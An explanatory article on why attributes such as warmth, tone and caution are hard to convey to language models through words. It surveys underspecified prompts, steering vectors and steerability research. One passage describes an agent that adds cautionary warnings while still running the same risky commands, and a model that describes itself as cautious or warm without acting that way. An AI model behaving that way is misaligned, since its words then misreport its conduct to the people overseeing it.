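# Attributes of AI behaviour that are hard to specify in words

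## What it means for an attribute to lack words

People direct large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mostly by writing to them. This works well for requests such as a reply in French, a limit of 200 words or a table with three columns. It works less well for attributes such as tone, literary style, tolerance of risk or degree of caution. An attribute is a property of a model's behaviour that comes in degrees or kinds, and people often know which degree or kind they want but cannot write an instruction that produces it.

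A shop's staff might instruct its customer service assistant to be "warm but not gushing". If a customer reports that flowers for a funeral have not arrived, the instruction rules out a curt reply and a row of exclamation marks. It does not specify whether condolences should take up one sentence or three, whether they should come before or after the delivery details, or whether warmth includes practical help, such as offering a refund before the customer asks. It also does not specify how warm to be with the next customer, who only wants to change an address. The staff could probably look at five draft replies and agree on the best one, but they have not written down their reasons for choosing it and may not know what those reasons are.

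The model will still produce a reply. A model's default for an attribute is what it does when nothing in its input settles that attribute. Defaults come from training, both the text the model learned from and the developer's later adjustments. An instruction shifts the default, and the default still determines whatever the instruction leaves open. The shop gets the model's usual version of "warm but not gushing", which may not be the one its staff had in mind.

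### Ways of conveying an attribute

A channel is any means by which a person conveys to a model how it should behave. The most familiar channel is prompting, which conveys an attribute through text in the model's input, with or without examples. Prompting does not change the model's parameters, which are the numbers, often many billions, that are set during training and determine how the model turns input into output.

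Fine-tuning is further training that does change the parameters, using examples or feedback. The shop could fine-tune the model on a few thousand replies that its staff wrote, and nobody would have to describe what the replies have in common. Staff could also give feedback by repeatedly picking the better of two replies. A developer can use those choices to train a preference model, which predicts which of two outputs people would prefer. Developers call it a reward model when they use its predictions as a score for training another model.

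A further channel works on the model's internal activity. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, its activations. A steering vector is a direction in these activations that someone adds while the model runs, to strengthen or weaken an attribute. To compute one for warmth, a researcher collects warm and neutral answers to the same questions, runs both sets through the model and records the activations, h, at one layer. The researcher then averages each set and subtracts:

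v = (mean of h with the attribute) − (mean of h without it)

Because the questions match, their subject matter appears in both averages and largely cancels. When the model later answers a new question, the researcher adds a multiple of v at the same layer:

h becomes h + αv

The number α sets how much of v is added to an activation. Real activations have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. If the warm answers average (0.9, 0.2) and the neutral ones average (0.3, 0.4), then v is the difference, (0.6, −0.2). With α at 0.5, an activation of (0.5, 0.5) becomes (0.8, 0.4). A negative α moves the activation in the opposite direction, and an α of zero leaves it unchanged.

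A researcher can do this without defining warmth, as long as someone can sort or produce texts that have it and texts that lack it. But v captures every average difference between the two sets, so if the warm answers were also longer, v will partly encode length. Doubling α doubles the added vector, but does not necessarily make the replies twice as warm.

### Four different difficulties

When people say that an attribute is hard to put into words, they may mean that no word for it exists, that the word doesn't specify how much of it is wanted, that they can recognise it but can't state criteria for it, or that the word changes what the model says but not what it does. These problems have different remedies, so it helps to distinguish them.

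In the simplest case, a language has no single word for the attribute. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) gives the example of the Dutch "gezelligheid", a sense of warmth and cosiness in company, which has no one-word English equivalent. Linguists study such gaps as differences in codability, which *Culture shapes how we describe facial expressions* (2024) treats as a continuum of how easy something is to describe. That paper quotes the linguist Charles Hockett, who held that languages differ less in what their speakers can say than in what is "relatively easy to say".

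*Differential coding of perception in the world's languages* (Majid, Roberts and colleagues, 2018) found that languages differ fundamentally in which senses they have systematic vocabulary for, and that cultural preoccupations explain part of the difference. Most languages have a poor vocabulary for smell. According to *Not All Flavor Expertise Is Equal* (2016), most people can correctly name only about half of a set of everyday odours such as cinnamon and peanut butter, and English speakers mostly describe a smell by its source ("like a banana") or by metaphor. But *The intentionality of smell*, citing fieldwork by Majid and Burenhult, reports that the Jahai, nomadic hunter-gatherers on the Malay Peninsula, have a vocabulary for odours comparable to their vocabulary for colours. Such gaps depend on the particular language and its speakers' habits, and speakers can work around them with comparisons,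 as people do for tone when they ask a chatbot to write "like a kind nurse".

Hewitt and colleagues concede that a long enough description might convey any concept that has no word, but they object that relying on descriptions is cumbersome. Someone without the word "house" would have to describe a house every time, and could not form the word "houseboat". They propose new words, including tokens whose meaning a model learns from examples.

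More often, a word for the attribute exists but doesn't specify how much of it is wanted. Most readers can say which of two replies is warmer, but "warm" doesn't mark a point on the scale. Adding "slightly" or "very" narrows the range, but the writer and the model may place its boundaries differently. A word limit avoids this problem because length has a shared unit, which warmth, formality and caution lack.

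A larger vocabulary does not help when people can recognise an attribute but can't state criteria for it. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) tells the reader to describe the aroma of coffee and asks why it can't be done: "Do we lack the words? And for what are words lacking?" He then asks where anyone got the idea that such a description must be possible. He later remarks that a person may be able to tell a genuine look of love from a pretended one and yet be quite unable to describe the difference. He does not attribute this to a lack of words, since people could introduce new ones, and suggests that a talented painter might be able to show the difference in a picture.

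*The intentionality of smell* makes a similar distinction for the Jahai, who can name and classify a smell and still have nothing to say about what it is like to experience it. That private experience matters little for directing a model. The shop's staff want certain replies, and anyone can read a reply, so it only matters whether the staff can say what sets the good ones apart.

Michael Polanyi's *Tacit Knowing* (1962) explains why words might fail to specify an attribute. It begins, "There are things that we know but cannot tell." One of its examples is reading a mood from a face, which people do while identifying the signs only vaguely. British police at the time had witnesses pick the closest eyes, lips and chin from a file of 550 facial features, and the composite picture still served as only one clue among others. Polanyi argues that people rely on such details to attend to the whole,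 and so do not attend to the details themselves. In the same way, a reader who finds a reply gushing relies on word choice, punctuation and timing, but reports only the overall impression.

Polanyi allows that the particulars can come to light. In one experiment the article cites, psychologists showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects came to expect the shock at the right syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked which they were. Once someone pointed out the right ones, the subjects could observe them easily. So a person's failure to state criteria today doesn't prove that nobody ever could. Polanyi also gives a reason not to expect too much of examples. When a teacher explains a word by pointing at an instance, the pupil still has to discover which feature counts, because the teacher has not managed to tell them. A model given sample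 replies likewise has to work out which of their features matter.

The last difficulty is that even a well-chosen word can change how a model talks without changing what it does. An agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) that is told to be cautious may add warnings to its messages while running the same risky commands. An assistant told to be warm may express sympathy about a funeral and then recite the standard refund policy. Rewording the request may help, but the only way to find out is to look at what the model does, since it may also describe itself as cautious or warm without acting that way.

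### How much a description can carry

A result from information theory seems to set a limit on all attempts to describe an attribute. The data processing inequality states that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. A photocopy of a photograph may lose detail, and it cannot gain detail about the scene. Let P be a person's preference, W the description that the person writes and M the behaviour of a model that learns about P only through W. Then

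I(P; M) ≤ I(P; W)

where I, the mutual information, measures in bits how far knowledge of one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In plain terms, a model that sees only a description cannot learn more about the preference than the description contains.

Suppose warmth had eight distinguishable levels, each equally likely to be the one the shop wanted, and the staff wanted level six. Specifying one of eight levels takes three bits of information. If "warm" means levels five to eight and "not gushing" excludes level eight, three levels remain. The phrase has conveyed about 1.4 of the three bits, and a model with no other information will pick the right level one time in three.

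In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to records of human judgments. They compare learners given the training data, the data compressed into text, or the data compressed into formulas. They expect the text to carry no more signal than the data, and the formulas no more than the text. They find that a model trained on examples can predict part of a shared preference that cannot be predicted from written criteria, but they do not claim that this part consists of tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense.

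The inequality is sound, but it does not set a fixed limit on how much language can convey. Text can be any length and can include numbers and examples. The shop's staff could write "level six of eight" and attach a sample reply for each level, which would be enough to specify the attribute in the toy case. They could also paste every choice they have made between two replies into the prompt. Nothing would be lost, so under the inequality the model could learn everything in that record of choices. The claim that an attribute cannot be put into words is therefore plausible only if "words" means a general description without examples.

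The channel's limits are mostly practical. Few people will write ten thousand words on the tone of a delivery notice, and those who cannot state their criteria would not know what to write. A model may also use a message poorly. The inequality applies to the best possible use of a message, but a real model may do better with one clear sentence than with a thousand recorded choices that contain more information.

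A short description can also draw on what the model already knows. *Natural language alignment*, an essay on an AI safety forum, considers giving a powerful model a collection of safety research and a simple command to be aligned in the sense used in that research. It reports the usual objection, that such a short command cannot hold enough information, and replies that the rest comes from the model's training text and its own reasoning. Similarly, "warm" brings in much that the model has learned about how people use the word. The inequality still holds for any given prior knowledge. But the model's prior knowledge is about warmth as people in general understand it, so where the staff's taste differs, they have to supply the extra information.

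### Necessary and insufficient

Although words leave so much open, LaCroix (2024) argues in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* that doing without them and letting models learn from behaviour alone would fail. The paper's main claim is that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment, where value alignment means making the objectives of AI systems match human values.

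The argument starts from the principal-agent problem, which can arise whenever one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent). LaCroix argues that its root is unequal information, though economists usually present it as a conflict of interests. In the standard economic model, a principal who knows everything the agent knows can write a contract that controls even an agent with opposed interests. Delegation can also go wrong without any conflict. Suppose the principal picks a number, the agent has to guess it, and both win a prize if the guess is right. Their interests are identical, but the agent will still usually guess wrong. The shop's assistant is in much the same situation with level six. If alignment is fundamentally a problem of transferring information, then complex cases need a rich means of transfer. LaCroix holds that language is uniquely suited to this because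 its parts combine to convey information "to an arbitrary degree of specificity".

On this view, learning from behaviour is a poor substitute for a spoken explanation, because many objectives could explain the same actions. When an employee prefers one reply to another, the reason could be its warmth, its brevity or its use of the customer's name. It would take many such choices to tell these reasons apart, whereas the employee can say which one it was in a sentence.

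LaCroix considers language necessary for alignment but not sufficient, and points out that people who share a language often fail to align their values. For attributes, the argument is weakest where it claims that combining words makes a message more specific. This works when writer and reader already agree on what the words mean, but they may not agree on the words for degrees of warmth. LaCroix also accepts that neural networks can capture implicit knowledge that people find hard to express as rules. The shop's staff may therefore need words to tell the model that tone matters, and examples to show it how much warmth they want.

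## What models do when a prompt leaves a requirement out

People often don't think to mention an attribute in a prompt. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied what models do in that situation in *What Prompts Don't Say*. They call a prompt underspecified when it omits an essential requirement, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. In one of their examples, a travel assistant's prompt asks for a casual tone and forbids bookings, but does not mention visas or the weather. One model might remind a traveller to China about the visa and another might not, and both would have followed the prompt.

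The researchers had a written sentence for every requirement in the study, so someone could have included any of them in a prompt. The study therefore shows how models fall back on defaults when a prompt omits a requirement, not that the requirements are hard to put into words. Its method also screened out many attributes that are hard to state. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to propose some of the requirements, and told it to suggest only objective, measurable ones. They listed "The output should be interesting" as a bad requirement because they considered it subjective. A few vaguer requirements still came in from real prompts, such as being "friendly, casual, and enthusiastic about travel".

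### How the study removed requirements

The study had three tasks: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. For each task, the researchers took 200 inputs from an existing dataset. They collected possible requirements from published prompts and used GPT-4o to generate more, both by listing what could go wrong and by analysing mistakes in smaller models' outputs. Three people marked the requirements they considered important for the task, and the researchers kept 20 per task, each marked by at least one person.

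Each prompt contained a one-line description of the task and ten of the 20 requirements. To select the ten, the researchers treated the list as a circle and took ten neighbouring requirements, starting from a different place each time. Each requirement therefore appeared in half of the prompts, and the prompts were about equally complex. The researchers could then compare how often a model met the same requirement when the prompt included it and when it didn't.

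A Python script or another model, GPT-4.1 mini, checked each output against all 20 requirements, including those missing from the prompt. GPT-4.1 mini followed a written plan for each check. A human annotator reviewed 1,095 of the verdicts and agreed with 95.6% of them on average.

### Which requirements the defaults cover

The researchers tested GPT-4o, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Leaving a requirement out reduced accuracy, the share of outputs that met it, by 22.6% on average and by up to 93.1%. But in 41.1% of cases the models met an unstated requirement with over 98% accuracy, which the researchers describe as guessing it. For 65% of the requirements, at least one combination of model and prompt guessed correctly.

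Models often open an explanation of code with a high-level summary without being told to, but they are much less reliable at warning travellers about weather that could affect their plans. The summary is a format requirement, and models guessed format requirements in 70.7% of cases. Yang and colleagues suggest that such conventions are so widespread that developers have built them into models through later training. The weather warning is a conditional requirement, because it applies only to some trips, and models guessed conditional requirements in 22.9% of cases. This figure may be too high, because the checkers counted a conditional requirement as met whenever it did not apply.

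Models guessed 32.0% of unstated style requirements, the category closest to tone and warmth. This is weak evidence about style in general, since only ten of the 60 requirements concerned it (and only five concerned format). The overall rate also depends on which requirements researchers collect. When Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with health advice and lesson planning, models guessed only 25.1% of unstated requirements.

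### When a default changes

Suppose the flower shop's staff never mention warmth in the prompt, but the model's default replies are as warm as they would like. The staff have no reason to add an instruction. They notice the omission only when the default changes, and by then the shop may already have sent customers some curt replies.

Yang and colleagues compared three successive versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 70B. Most updates left accuracy about the same or improved it. But accuracy fell by more than 20% in an update for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. In the health and lesson tasks, regressions were again almost twice as common for unstated requirements (4.3% against 2.3%). When the prompt didn't ask for text that readers could skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce it than the May version.

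For an application that relies on 20 unstated requirements, a 5.9% risk per requirement amounts to about one large loss per update. Developers can't always avoid updates. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a company with over a dozen products built on language models. Roughly every 12 months, a model is withdrawn and the company has to move every product that uses it to another one.

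Model developers announce some changes in default behaviour. In 2025, Anthropic told customers that they might have to ask explicitly for the "above and beyond" behaviour that earlier versions of Claude had shown unprompted. OpenAI advises that customer-facing uses of GPT-5.5 may need explicit guidance on warmth. Defaults also differ between models from the same developer. According to Anthropic's current guide, *Prompting best practices*, the company's latest models are generally less verbose than earlier ones, but Claude Opus 5 can give long responses by default.

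A model's default can change even when the model isn't updated, because it also depends on the rest of the prompt. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on a given requirement varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt when the requirement was unstated. For example, whether models gave safety guidelines for solo travellers varied widely across prompts, even though this requirement did not conflict with any of the others. So editing one part of a prompt may change an attribute that the writer never mentioned.

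Running the same prompt several times may not reveal that a requirement is missing. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested models on short programming tasks with details left out. For between 50.3% and 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model and the version of the test, all ten attempts produced programs that behaved the same way, so a developer looking for disagreement between attempts would have seen no warning sign. Agreement shows only that the model has a stable default, which may not be what the user wants.

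### Stating every requirement

Yang and colleagues found that writing every requirement into the prompt helps less than one might expect. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. When the prompt contained 19 requirements, average accuracy fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3.

Some requirements conflicted. For example, asking for an explanation that suits people with little knowledge of coding made models less likely to describe error handling or software dependencies. Accuracy also fell on some requirements with no obvious conflict. GPT-4o's accuracy on using analogies and examples fell by 81.3%, which the researchers attribute to its limited ability to follow many instructions at once.

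Newer models still have this problem, at least with strict constraints. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models between one and 12 constraints that a program could check, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing exactly three paragraphs. The chance of meeting all of them fell below 50% at seven constraints for GPT-5.5, the best model tested, at six for Claude Opus 4.7, and at three or fewer for 12 of the models. Failures were nearly independent, so the chance of meeting every constraint was roughly the product of the chances of meeting each one. If the same held for GPT-4o in Yang and colleagues' study, an average accuracy of 85% would mean that fewer than one reply in 20 met all 19 requirements. However, Vasileva's constraints are stricter than most instructions about style, since a 48-word text fails if the target is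 50.

Yang and colleagues propose choosing deliberately what to state. They tested two ways of improving a prompt automatically, both of which scored each candidate prompt against the full list of requirements. One rewrites the prompt, for instance by merging related instructions and putting them in a more logical order. The other treats each requirement as a switch, rᵢ, which is 1 if the prompt states it and 0 if not, and searches for the settings that maximise

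f(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)

where f is the average accuracy across all requirements, stated or not. With 19 requirements there are more than 500,000 combinations, so the method uses a statistical search to find a good one in a small number of trials. It tends to drop the requirements that the model meets by default. The two methods improved accuracy by 4.8% on average, and the search also shortened prompts by more than 40%.

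A prompt that relies on defaults in this way suits only the model it was tested on. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend that developers keep a full list of requirements, including those they leave out of the prompt, and check all of them whenever the prompt or the model changes.

The developer first has to discover what belongs on the list. Yang and colleagues estimate how many outputs someone must read to have probability p of noticing that a requirement is missing:

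N = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

Here q is the chance that any one output reveals the problem. It is the product of the chances that the requirement applies, that the output violates it and that the reader notices. If a requirement applies to 20% of inputs, the model violates it in half of those cases and the reader always notices, then q is 0.1, and the reader needs to see 29 outputs to have a 95% chance of finding the problem. If the reader notices only half of the violations, which seems plausible for a slightly wrong tone, the reader needs to see 59.

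*Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) supports the view that people have to supply the missing information. It found that the losses from underspecified prompts "can hardly be reduced without user knowledge". Giving users guidelines on what to include led to average gains of 15% to 82%, depending on the benchmark.

The remedy has a further weakness for attributes that are hard to state, because it needs a reliable check for each requirement. A script can count characters, and a model can look for a mention of visas. But to monitor "warm but not gushing", the shop's staff would need either a description precise enough for a model to apply or a set of replies they had already judged. Yang and colleagues note that when a checker gives inconsistent verdicts, the requirement is probably ambiguous.

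### Whether stronger models infer more

Users now leave more for models to infer than they did in 2023. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025 and found a shift of 14.9 percentage points from stating the requested action explicitly to leaving it implicit.

Yang and colleagues' comparison only partly supports this idea. The reasoning model o3-mini guessed 44.7% of unstated requirements, about a fifth more than Llama 3.3. But when they analysed what explained differences in average accuracy, they found a significant effect for the type of requirement but not for the choice of model.

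The best evidence in its favour comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of the agent's system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's request) for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The old prompt told Claude to write no comments in code by default, and never more than one short line. The new one tells it to match the comment density, naming and idiom of the surrounding code. The newer models evidently need fewer rules, but the new instruction doesn't leave commenting to the model's default, because it uses the user's code as an example. The evaluations may also miss a change in tone, since they only detect losses in what they measure.

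Tests of unstated requirements show less steady progress. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated phone tasks with requirements that the user did not mention but the model could discover. In one task, the user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague, using one earphone each from the colleague's pair. The model should switch the sound from stereo to mono and centre the balance, which is shifted towards one ear. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the requirements in 48.3% of tasks. GPT-5 scored 44.9%, but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 scored only 20.5% and 33.7%. The low scores partly reflect the choice of tasks, because the researchers discarded those that every leading model they tried could pass. The drop after GPT-5 still shows that a newer version can be worse at inferring what users want.

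A prompt can also leave out information that a model cannot infer. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Distillation for Scalable Device Control Benchmarking*, tested models on controlling simulated devices in homes, cars and phones. When they replaced exact requests with vague ones, GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell by 36.3 percentage points. For example, a request to set a bedroom lamp to 20% brightness became a request to make it "a little dimmer", but they still scored the result against the original target. A model can look up the lamp's current brightness, but it cannot find out that the user wants exactly 20%. Part of the drop is therefore due to missing information that a more capable model would also lack.

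Current models often don't ask about a requirement that the prompt leaves out. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details such as the period of interest or the desired form of answer from questions to three research agents, one of them based on GPT-5.4. The agents often filled the gaps with assumptions from their training instead of asking. Their answers met the user's needs less well, but the cited sources supported them about as well as before, so a user who checked the citations would not have noticed the problem.

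Models also tend to overlook style when their task is to ask questions. *ReqElicitGym* (2026) had models interview simulated users to uncover requirements the users had not mentioned. The models uncovered a fair share of the requirements about content and interaction, but almost every model uncovered less than 1% of those about style.

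## Rewriting a text by a requested amount

Even when a prompt names an attribute and specifies how far to change it, the model may change it by too much or too little (miscalibration), or change another attribute that the user wanted left alone (a side effect). *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) measured both by asking models to rewrite texts, for instance to make them slightly harder to read and much less formal. The four attributes studied were reading difficulty, formality, lexical diversity and length. Each has an ordinary name and a formula that scores it, so the failures the study found do not come from a missing word or from criteria that nobody can state.

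### Scoring a text from 0 to 1

For reading difficulty, the researchers used the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which estimates the US school grade that a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

For formality they used the Heylighen-Dewaele score, which rests on the observation that formal writing depends less on its context and uses different parts of speech:

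formality = (A − B + 100) ÷ 2

Here A is the percentage of words that are nouns, adjectives, prepositions or articles, and B is the percentage that are pronouns, verbs, adverbs or interjections. The lexical diversity score is the average number of consecutive words it takes for the share of distinct words to fall below a threshold, usually 0.72. Length is the word count.

To put the four scores on a common scale, the researchers collected 8,303 texts from news sites, Reddit, novels and recaps of television episodes. They then scaled each score so that the middle 95% of its values ran from 0 to 1.

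| Attribute | Value at 0 | Value at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty (school grade) | 2.8 | 12.9 |
| Formality | 40.4 | 69.1 |
| Lexical diversity | 44.8 | 128.5 |
| Length (words) | 78 | 1,509 |

Each text and each user's goal is then a point in a four-dimensional space, which the researchers call goal-space. They paired each of 64 texts with 32 goals, for a total of 2,048 requests. Each goal differed from its text by 0.1 to 0.7 on each of three attributes and matched it on the fourth.

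A template turned these numbers into words, using "slightly" for a change below 0.2, "much" for a change above 0.5 and no modifier in between. The prompt also included an instruction to change nothing else, even if the result sounded awkward. Before calculating the errors, the researchers sorted the changes into the same ranges, so a model did not have to match the exact number behind "slightly".

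### Separating miscalibration from side effects

Let z₀ be the original text's position in goal-space, z* the goal and ẑ the position of the model's rewrite. The steering error is the straight-line distance between the goal and the rewrite:

steering error = ‖z* − ẑ‖

The researchers split this error into a part that lies along the line from z₀ to z* and a part at right angles to that line:

miscalibration = (error along the line) ÷ ‖z* − z₀‖

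orthogonality = (error at right angles to the line) ÷ ‖ẑ − z₀‖

The study measures side effects with orthogonality, which is 0 if the text moved only along the requested line and 1 if it moved only at right angles to it.

Suppose a text is scored only on reading difficulty and formality. It starts at (0.4, 0.4), and the user wants it at (0.7, 0.4), which is harder to read but no more formal. The model's rewrite scores (0.6, 0.6). It falls 0.1 short on difficulty and adds 0.2 of unrequested formality, so the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.2²), or 0.22. Miscalibration is the shortfall divided by the requested change, 0.1 ÷ 0.3, or 0.33. Orthogonality is the unrequested change divided by the total distance the text moved, 0.2 ÷ 0.28, or 0.71.

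### How far the models missed

Llama 3.3 70B, the largest Llama model in the study, had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing a random level for each attribute. The model's median orthogonality was 0.718, so a typical rewrite strayed from the requested direction about as much as the one in the example.

Larger models were better calibrated. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 0.455 in the 70-billion-parameter version. Orthogonality hardly improved with size. Models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen showed a similar pattern.

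Texts often became more formal when the prompt asked only for them to be harder to read. Requests that went against this tendency were more difficult to satisfy. Llama 3.3's median error was 0.404 when the prompt asked for difficulty and formality to move in the same direction, and 0.535 when it asked for opposite directions. It is therefore harder to get a formal letter in simple words than in difficult ones.

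Side effects also occur with broader style words. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (Cho, Yuan et al., 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with 13 style words common in published chatbot prompts, such as "friendly" and "professional". A separate model judged whether each styled reply or a neutral one of about the same length showed more of a given attribute. If a style word affected nothing else, the styled reply would win half of the comparisons on every other attribute, but its win rate differed from 50% by an average of 16.6 percentage points.

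Some of these shifts are harmless, since few people would mind a friendly reply that also seemed caring. But asking for friendliness in everyday conversation made six of the eight models seem less professional. Cho and colleagues tried to undo such effects with extra instructions, steering vectors and two kinds of fine-tuning. These methods often restored the lost attribute but commonly weakened the requested one. The researchers suggest that the same choices of words and content affect both attributes.

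### Whether the model could have written it

A large steering error could mean that the model is unable to write the wanted text, or that it is able to and the instruction fails to bring it out. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, express this difference as two gaps, measured by how much the user values each output:

producibility gap = (best possible output) − (best output the model can produce)

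steerability gap = (best output the model can produce) − (output the user gets)

Chang and colleagues tested for the steerability gap with best-of-N sampling, in which the model answers the same prompt N times and the researchers keep the rewrite with the lowest steering error. With only four attempts, the small Llama 3.1 8B reached a median error of 0.404. The best single-attempt result in the study was GPT-4.1's 0.429. The small model could therefore write texts closer to the goal than it usually did, and at least part of the failure was that the instruction did not reliably lead it to produce them.

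However, such rewrites are rare. The researchers went up to 128 attempts, and each doubling lowered the median error by at most 0.031. The method also needs a formula to pick the best draft. For an attribute without one, a person would have to read all the drafts.

People struggle to close this gap by rewording their prompts. Vafa and colleagues had language models restyle news headlines, then asked people to prompt the same model to reproduce each restyled headline, so every target was one the model could write. People had five attempts and could not use words that appeared only in the target, which makes the task harder than ordinary prompting. Raters were very satisfied only 17% of the time, and the last attempt was closer to the target than the first only about half the time.

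More detailed prompts also did little to reduce side effects in Chang and colleagues' study. The researchers removed the instruction to change nothing else and added editing advice, such as combining short sentences. This reduced Llama 3.1 8B's median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but orthogonality stayed high.

Reinforcement learning, a form of fine-tuning that rewards a model for better outputs, had a larger effect. Chang and colleagues used it to reduce Llama 3.1 8B's steering error on a simpler task, which involved only reading difficulty and formality, with one change requested at a time. The mean error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, compared with 0.210 for the best of 128 attempts by the untrained model.

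The improvement came from calibration. Mean miscalibration fell from 0.986 to 0.294, while orthogonality rose from 0.147 to 0.160. The comparison is a little unfair to the trained model, because the untrained one copied the source text unchanged in 13.2% of cases, and an unchanged text has no side effects.

The researchers also report that training made control of the two attributes more independent. Before training, mean orthogonality was 0.114 higher for requests in opposite directions than for requests in the same direction. Afterwards, the two differed by only 0.005. But the gap shrank mainly because the score for same-direction requests got worse, rising from 0.216 to 0.322, while the score for opposite-direction requests barely improved, from 0.330 to 0.317.

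### What "slightly" means to a model

Chang and colleagues accept that some miscalibration is unavoidable, since a model has no access to the range they assigned to each modifier. Their ranges for length are also far from ordinary usage. A request for a "longer" text, with no modifier, meant adding about 290 to 720 words, however short the original was, so a model that doubled a 100-word text would have fallen short. Some of the measured miscalibration therefore reflects the researchers' choice of ranges rather than a mistake that a user would notice.

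Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to set the share of architects' time that goes to innovation, after an instruction to spend "slightly", "considerably" or "drastically" more time on it. Ten such modifiers produced only five different median answers. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all led to 50%, "moderately" to 45% and "drastically" to 70%.

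When the prompt stated the current share, that number usually affected the result more than the choice of word. From a starting point of 75%, the median result was 80% for all ten words. From 89%, "drastically" usually raised the share to about 91%, while "dramatically" almost always left it unchanged. Tabach tested one model on one task and did not test people, so it is unclear whether people would draw finer distinctions between the words.

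When Tabach's prompt gave an exact percentage, the model set exactly that percentage. Numbers work less well for attributes with no shared unit. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) asked models for stories with a given formality between 0 and 1, as scored by a trained classifier. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model missed the requested value by about 0.25 on average, while random values would miss by 0.33. In a longer test, the researchers told smaller models each story's score and whether it was too formal or too informal, and the models often overcorrected. For two of the three models, five examples in the first prompt helped more than repeated feedback.

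Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, found a similar weakness in instructions such as "formality: 2/7". Each step up the seven-point scale raised the intensity that a judging model perceived by only 0.32 points on average, where 1 would be perfect. They did better with a method that measures how a phrase such as "in a formal tone" changes the probability, p, of each possible next token, and then multiplies that change by a number λ:

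log p(new) = log p(without phrase) + λ × [log p(with phrase) − log p(without phrase)]

The phrase selects the attribute to change, and λ sets the amount. At 0 the phrase has no effect, and larger values exaggerate its effect. This method raised the average to 0.61 points per step, although the judging model agreed only moderately with human ratings.

### Crude scores and linked attributes

The formulas in Chang and colleagues' study are easy to criticise. In one example, the trained model was asked to make a news article much more informal and wrote that a singer was "just totally getting roasted on Twitter". The formality score fell as requested, but the reading grade rose from 9.9 to 12.6 because the average sentence grew from 23 to 33 words. Under the framework, this increase counts as a side effect, though many readers would not find the chatty version harder to read.

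As a check, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B to compare original texts with their rewrites. Its judgments matched the formulas in about 73% of cases for reading difficulty and formality, and in 67% for lexical diversity. They matched in only 84% of cases for length, which only requires counting, so Llama's errors probably caused some of the disagreement.

None of the four scores measures whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning. Chang and colleagues discarded rewrites that were unrelated to the source, but one that dropped important facts could still count as a success. According to *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026), models rewriting text to a set reading level often miss the level and change the meaning. The paper recommends combining several measures of readability and checking separately that the content is preserved.

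Another objection is that difficult prose is usually more formal, so a model that raises both may only be following normal usage. Many users would be happy with that, and the study may overstate how often users have a problem, since it gives unusual combinations of goals the same weight as common ones. But its prompts included an explicit instruction to leave other attributes alone, and the two formulas count different things, so a model can control them separately. The trained model once made a text both more formal and easier to read by using longer words while cutting the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5.

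Studies with other measures, some on newer models, also find weak control. For *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) had models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 write five versions of an answer to each of 98 scientific questions, for readers ranging from a college student to a senior researcher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 controlled jargon best, but the share of unfamiliar words rose at every step for only 46% of the questions. Five versions in random order would show this pattern less than 1% of the time, but users who tried such versions in a chat interface often found neighbouring levels hard to tell apart. The Flesch-Kincaid formula, which Panigrahi and August consider unreliable, showed similar trends.

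Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable results in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*. They asked three mid-sized models for five levels of attributes such as humour, politeness and formality, and used GPT-4.1 as the judge instead of formulas. With one attribute in the prompt, the judged order often matched the requested order closely, with rank correlations of up to 1.00. This shows that the models could put the levels in order, but each level may not have had the intended strength. Adding a second attribute usually made control worse, by an amount that depended on the model. When a story prompt also set a level of persuasiveness, the correlation for humour fell from 0.81 to 0.36 for an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, but only from 0.92 to 0.90 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

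## Writing in a particular author's style

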